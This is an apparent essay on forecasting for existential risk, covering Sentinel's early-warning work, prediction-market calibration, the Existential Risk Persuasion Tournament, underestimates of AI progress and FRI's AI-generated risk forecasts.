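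Sentinel differs from Zhang's design mainly in that it publishes its forecasts. Its founders hope that a public record will give them the readers and reputation to be heard in a crisis. The newsletter grew from 552 subscribers in November 2024 to 3,936 a year later, and Sur and Sempere say its readers include staff of AI companies and the US government. The organisation is also far smaller than Zhang's minimum of 50 people. In late 2025 it was spending about $300,000 a year and employed the equivalent of half an engineer and five part-time forecasters, who accepted less than the market rate.

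Sentinel's founders wanted $1.6 million and had about $700,000. With more money, the software would scan some 100,000 Reddit communities for early signs of new diseases, unrest or AI incidents, translate Chinese military news, and look for clusters of unusual symptoms on social media. The founders had put no money into emergency response. For that, they wanted $130,000 for an alert system through which volunteers could register their skills, $150,000 a year for someone to lead the work, $100,000 in cash that they could spend within 24 hours, and $45,000 for three practice drills. Zhang thought emergency response was the part most likely to prevent another wasted warning, and it would have cost $425,000 in total. Sur and Sempere agree that much of Sentinel's impact depends on it, and say they gave it less attention that year for lack of funds.

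Their plans partly answer Zhang's critic. In one imagined emergency, someone uses AI to spread persuasive falsehoods on a large scale, perhaps to make people flee a city. Sentinel's forecasters notice small tests of the technique. The response team then works out who is behind them, pays engineers to build software that recognises the messages, and offers it to the public. These are specific actions, though nobody has shown that a few volunteers could carry them out quickly enough.

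Sempere and Sur also point to VaccinateCA, a group of volunteers who telephoned pharmacies during the COVID-19 vaccine rollout to find out which had doses. Its information was soon better than the government's, and they credit it with saving thousands of lives. This is good evidence that private citizens can outperform officials in an emergency, but weaker evidence for forecasting, because the pandemic was already well known and an early warning would have helped the volunteers little. Unlike Sentinel's founders, some of its early sceptics thought it should stick to foresight and leave response to others.

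Sentinel correctly expected the WHO to declare the 2024 mpox outbreak an international emergency. This was useful, but predicting an official announcement is easier than finding an outbreak before officials do. By November 2025, Sentinel's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1777, which is better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. However, if 23% of the events in its questions happened, answering 23% every time would get about the same score. Sur and Sempere say they do not know what to compare Sentinel's score with.

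They nevertheless estimate that a fully funded Sentinel would reduce existential risk by 3.5 basis points (0.035 percentage points), with a range from 0.4 to 11, at a cost of roughly $460,000 per basis point. Their benchmark for a good investment is $20 million per basis point, based on dividing $20 billion of available funding by a 10% risk. The founders warn that their estimate may be too optimistic. No one can check it against events, and nearly all of it must rest on assumptions about how people would respond to an alert.

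### What a million forecasts show

An alert threshold is only as reliable as the probabilities behind it. The largest test of such probabilities so far is by Justin Dickerson, Michael Gilead and three colleagues at Tel Aviv University, who published it in the journal PNAS in October 2026. An earlier version was titled *The knowability of the future*. They collected about a million forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering twelve subjects and periods from hours to years. They compared the stated probabilities with what happened and found that the crowds were well calibrated overall.

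NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) reports that calibration was already good after the first quarter of a contract's life. Later forecasts were more accurate mainly because people got better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. But the crowds overestimated the chance of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those involving elections. Conflict and technology are two of the subjects an early-warning centre would care about most. If its forecasters shared the bias, their forecasts would pass the warning threshold too often. They could try to correct for it, but the average error across all conflict questions is a poor guide to how far to lower a forecast of nuclear war. Forecasters also tend to underestimate AI progress, so lowering all technology forecasts could make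 those about AI worse.

The economist Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, wrote of the overall result, "Can't beat that." Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, thinks a better result is possible. A market can be perfectly calibrated and still uninformative, like a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every morning in a place where it rains on half of all days.

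Decker's objection is especially serious for rare catastrophes. In the invented example above, a forecaster who said 0.1% every year would be perfectly calibrated but would never warn anyone. That forecaster's expected Brier score would be about 0.00100, compared with about 0.00093 for the centre that detects 90% of catastrophes and states the correct probability after each alarm or quiet year. The scores are nearly the same, although only the centre could save anybody. Neither a good calibration chart nor a good average score can therefore show that an early-warning centre works.

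### Forecasting inside governments

Zhang's third variant would put the centre inside a national government, most likely the US government. A government could act on a warning with far more people and money than any charity, and better forecasts might improve its other decisions too. But Zhang guessed that the disadvantages were greater. EA members would lose control over which questions the centre asked and how the answers were used, and the government might use its foresight against other countries. Many people had also tried to interest governments in forecasting, with limited success.

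US intelligence agencies have experimented with crowd forecasting for years. IARPA, which funds research for them, paid for tournaments that Tetlock's group took part in. According to an essay in Asterisk, these were among the first attempts to use crowds to monitor risks, and such monitoring is the one area where the questions people bet on match what readers want to know. Typical questions are whether Pakistan will attack India by Friday or whether a US bank will fail by the end of the month.

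Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, recalls an earlier attempt that failed for political reasons. In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, planned a prediction market on geopolitical events, but quickly dropped it after members of Congress objected to people betting on national security and some opponents said it could help terrorists. Misuse is still a concern, and Servan-Schreiber also mentions suspected insider trading on military operations in today's markets. An insider's bet might make the price more accurate, but it could also reveal the operation.

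A market open only to officials would avoid some of this but create other problems. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that it would work well only if analysts from different departments could trade on the same question, and secrecy rules are meant to keep much of their information apart. Officials also could not bet real money, and the institute cites analysis showing that markets on subjects other than sport are more accurate when traders use cash. Servan-Schreiber, who has worked on prediction markets for 25 years, says an experiment from the time of the DARPA dispute showed that real money was unnecessary. Even if that is right, secrecy remains a problem, which a small team with the necessary clearances, more like Zhang's firm than a market, would probably handle more easily.

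FRI's confidential advice to US national security officials shows how hard such work is to assess. To judge its benefit, an outsider would need a dated forecast, the decision officials were leaning towards before they saw it, and what they decided afterwards.

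## Can forecasts of existential risk be trusted, and whom do they persuade?

### Why rare, distant events are hard to score

Zhang did not know how long-range forecasting could improve, but suggested in *Potentially great ways forecasting can improve the longterm future* that improvement might require much deeper "inside-view" models, or detailed accounts of how a particular system works. Current forecasters rely more on comparisons with similar past cases. Choosing between the two approaches requires some way to measure their results.

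Forecasts of rare risks are hard to assess because the answers take a long time to arrive, and because a decade without a catastrophe provides very little evidence about who judged the risk correctly. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance, another gives it 10%, and it doesn't happen. The first gave that outcome a 99% chance and the second 90%, so the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the result favours the first forecaster over the second, is 0.99/0.90 = 1.1. Someone who initially thought the two were equally likely to be right should now give the first only a 52% chance of being right.

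Ten independent questions of this kind, all resolving without a catastrophe, give a ratio of 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6, and reaching 20 to 1 takes 32. If the dispute is between 0.1% and 1%, it takes more than 300. Even these numbers are optimistic, because real risks are not independent. One great-power war, for example, could cause several catastrophes. If humanity died out, nobody could score the forecasts.

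A better scoring rule solves part of the problem. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock 2022), published four days after Zhang's post, recommends replacing the Brier score with the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe a one in a thousand chance, another gives it one in a million, and it happens, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.998 and 0.999998. Their logarithmic scores are −6.9 and −13.8, and a forecaster who had said zero would get minus infinity, which no later scores could offset. But this large difference appears only if the catastrophe happens.

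Their main proposal, reciprocal scoring, scores forecasts before the event is due. The organisers divide accurate forecasters at random into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. A team can learn within days how well it predicted the other's estimate of, for example, the risk of an engineered pandemic over the next 25 years. If the teams cannot communicate, and each expects the other to think hard about the truth, then each team's best guess at the other's answer is its own honest estimate. Karger and colleagues report that on short-range questions this often produces forecasts as accurate as ordinary scoring does. They concede that two teams with the same misconception will agree and score well.

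Another approach is to look for short-range questions whose answers should change people's long-range views. Whether AI becomes strong at software engineering by 2030, for instance, might change someone's estimate of the danger in 2070. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and collected 75 such questions. People who disagree about 2070 can check the answers in 2030, though they still have to judge how much those answers matter.

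### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

FRI tried reciprocal scoring on a large scale in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to FRI and Bridget Williams, the 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Another summary, by Rose Hadshar and FRI, reverses the two numbers, but it also reports answers from 88 superforecasters, so the reversal must be a slip.)

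The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone and wrote down their reasons, and later joined teams, where they discussed their forecasts and tried to persuade one another. Each team kept a wiki with the best argument for its median forecast, the case for higher and lower ones, and the main disagreements. FRI paid for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy, and used reciprocal scoring for all questions about years after 2030.

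At the end, the median forecasts for 2100 were:

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from a pathogen | 0.012% | 1.01% |

Here, a catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people remain. In the last three rows, the experts specialize in the risk concerned. Only seven of them answered the pathogen question, which FRI kept out of the team discussions because discussing it might produce dangerous ideas.

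Four months of argument changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think participants looked for evidence to confirm their views when there was little danger of an embarrassing score. They support this by noting that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

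Participants who commented on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* offer more ordinary explanations for the failure to converge. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time the reasoning behind the original forecast was no longer fresh. The team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Many participants barely had a conversation, so the failure to converge is weaker evidence of stubbornness than it first appears.

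The experts were not typical of their fields either. FRI had recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, and about 42% of the experts had attended an EA meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters. The two groups disagreed about more than how soon powerful AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, existed by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The AI experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

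Reciprocal scoring seemed to favour the lower figures. The median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was 0.088% among the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's forecasts, and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. But the superforecasters beat the experts at this task only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They belong to a small community whose members have discussed forecasts for years, so they may have scored better because they knew their colleagues.

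Observed outcomes will resolve the dispute very slowly. If humanity survives to 2100, that will favour the superforecasters' 1% over the experts' 6% by a likelihood ratio of only 1.05.

### The first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and that both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did worse than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat extending the trend. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely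 events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

AI was the main exception. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the actual results on three written tests for language models and the International Mathematical Olympiad, while experts had given them 24.6%. For the Olympiad alone, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025, superforecasters had given the result 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

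Each of these four surprises favours the experts by a ratio of between 2.2 and 3.7, which is as much evidence as 8 to 14 of the uneventful questions described earlier. The ratios can't simply be multiplied together, because the same rapid improvement in AI lay behind all four results. The experts also expected faster change than the superforecasters did in carbon capture, but there they were further from the truth. They expected facilities to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million.

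FRI had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to believe, but it found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the various risks for 2100. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

### Forecasts of AI progress since then

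FRI now repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own as a panel member, with what happened. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, and most of the panel expected less. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

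Researchers in the field did little better on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize class in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by AI, that solves the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

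Some forecasts had AI progressing faster than it did. Todd finds that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put progress on the AI 2027 scenario's measurable predictions at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. Todd cites a range of 70 to 90%, which still makes the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts. A survey predicted that AI would score 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by the end of 2025, but the score reached 81%. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment so far.

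Underestimates this large are a problem for anyone who schedules safety work by forecasts. A company might plan to finish a safeguard in 2029 because forecasters expect AI to gain the matching dangerous ability in 2030. If the ability arrives three years early, as the FrontierMath scores did by Todd's forecast, the company spends two years without protection. It would do better to test for early signs of the ability, and refuse to go further until the safeguard works, than to rely on a date. It also needs to start work on the safeguard earlier than the median forecast suggests, which costs some money if progress turns out slower.

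The record doesn't show how much to raise estimates of catastrophe. Benchmark scores and economic effects have diverged, and the chance of mass death depends on how people use and control AI systems as well as on how capable the systems are. The superforecasters' answers about AGI imply that if they were wrong about the speed of AI progress, their estimate of extinction risk would rise about fourfold and still be well below the experts'.

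AI systems now make such estimates too. In September 2026 FRI launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that asks four leading models for their forecasts and publishes the median. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the results with LEAP's. Here they are beside the 2022 figures, for a catastrophe caused by AI that kills about a tenth of humanity or more:

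| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AIRO, 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The LEAP experts are less worried than the experts of 2022, despite AI's progress since then. FRI recruited a different group, so this may not mean that anyone changed their mind. AIRO's figures are close to those of the 2022 experts, but the estimates from its four models vary considerably, from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050.

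FRI takes AIRO seriously because AI systems now match superforecasters on ordinary short-range questions. The case for taking superforecasters seriously in 2022 also rested on their short-range accuracy, but neither group has a record on rare catastrophes. The models have probably also learned from the published human estimates, so their agreement with some of those estimates is not independent support. AIRO's advantage is that it can answer many related questions as often as anyone likes, which helps readers see which assumptions drive its estimates. For example, when FRI asked each model to assume that AI abilities six months later would be at the upper quartile of its own forecast, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

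### Are the superforecasters' figures "not-crazy"?

Zhang attached a condition to using superforecasters' estimates of existential risk for outreach: the figures must be "not-crazy" by longtermists' standards.

How much superforecasters' estimates differ from those many longtermists use depends on the risk. Hadshar compares the superforecasters' extinction estimates with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of existential catastrophe by 2120, which many longtermists use. Ord gives 0.1% for nuclear war, close to the superforecasters' 0.074%. His 10% for AI is about 26 times their figure, and his 3.3% for engineered pathogens is 330 times theirs. Ord also counts disasters that people survive but never recover from, though this is unlikely to explain a 330-fold difference.

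One interpretation is that longtermists should worry less, because the superforecasters had better records, had less reason to believe in the importance of existential risk, and kept their view after months of hearing the other side. Another is that the superforecasters failed because they applied habits that work for next year's elections to a technology with few precedents. Their results on AI support the second interpretation. But those results don't show that the experts' figures were right, since the experts also gave low odds to what happened, and accuracy on the resolved questions was unrelated to anyone's view of risk by 2100. The superforecasters' numbers deserve less trust than their reputation suggests, but no other group has shown that its numbers deserve more.

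This may not matter much for outreach. A 1% chance of extinction by 2100 amounts to about 80 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion, which is reason enough to care without longtermist philosophy. When FRI asked the superforecasters how they would spend an extra $10,000, or assign 100 new researchers, to reduce existential risk, they gave AI the largest share. A newcomer who accepted their low figures could still work on the problems that longtermists recommend.

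The condition itself is a bigger difficulty. If advocates publicise superforecasters' estimates only when they like them, listeners have little reason to be impressed. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock considered a related temptation, to score forecasters more harshly for underestimating existential risk than for overestimating it. They rejected this because they thought forecasters should report what they believe and let policymakers decide how cautious to be.

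How a forecast is worded can also matter more than who made it. In an FRI survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, put the risk of extinction about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. An FRI employee expected a weaker effect among experts and superforecasters, but even a thousandth of that effect would change a risk estimate by a factor of 1,000.

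Alexander thinks it is hard to get politicians to take forecasts seriously, but easy to get effective altruists to. If so, the forecasts mostly reach people who don't need persuading. FRI's chief executive, replying to *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, points to citations in the New York Times, The Economist and the International AI Safety Report, and to the influence of AI forecasts on people's choice of career. This evidence shows that the forecasts circulate widely, but not how many readers were unconcerned before they saw them. AI 2027, which has inspired popular YouTube videos, tells a story with dates, which may be easier to remember than a median forecast.

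### Should everyone forecast?

Zhang was only about 60% confident that teaching forecasting to the public does more good than harm, because of a worry that altruists would lose some of their "epistemic edge" over everyone else. Zhang thought that people concerned about existential risk were unusually altruistic and keen on forecasting, and that training would help average forecasters more than the best ones.

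The commenter who preferred 80 to 90% replied that this depends on how much altruism the problem requires. Hardly anyone wants to die in a pandemic, so a selfish official who forecasts well is already an ally. Altruists also need other institutions to cooperate with them, and people who forecast carefully may be more trustworthy in general. Another comment in the thread defended the worry, arguing that officials who hear that AI will be powerful and dangerous may remember only that it will be powerful. Even if less altruistic leaders prevent a disaster, they might preserve existing hierarchies where altruists would have built something far better.

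The commenter's argument is stronger for disasters that would hurt everyone, while Zhang's worry is stronger when one group could gain from a technology at others' expense. Neither offered evidence on how much forecasting practice improves the public's judgment.

Forecasting has since reached a mass audience, though in a form that neither of them discussed. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander 2026) describes how prediction markets went from an obscure and semi-illegal hobby to a multi-billion-dollar industry with the US President's son as an adviser. Abramovitch puts their total trading at around $500 billion a year. This counts every trade, so traders' losses are much smaller. Abramovitch objects to what people trade on, much of which is basketball players' statistics and whether the price of bitcoin will rise in the next five minutes. He knows of no evidence that such markets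 sharpen traders' skills or reveal good forecasters, as supporters sometimes claim. Alexander, who is far more enthusiastic about forecasting, complains that "degenerate sports gambling" attracts more customers than questions about the effects of a policy.

If that is right, the boom is a poor test of Zhang's idea. Someone who bets on basketball every night gets plenty of feedback, but only about basketball, and each dollar a trader wins comes from another trader. The public does gain some fairly accurate odds on elections and wars, which people can read without betting.

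The boom has not eliminated skilled forecasters' advantage either. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports an average Brier score of 0.086 for the company's forecasters on 16 races, against 0.101 for the market. The sample is small, the races are related, and the company was evaluating its own forecasters.

AI is a more serious threat to altruists' edge in forecasting. Alexander met a start-up founder who said the company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, one of the largest prediction markets. When anyone can buy forecasts as good as those of the best human forecasters, altruists can't keep that edge by not teaching the public to forecast. It would have to come from the questions they ask and their readiness to act on the answers.
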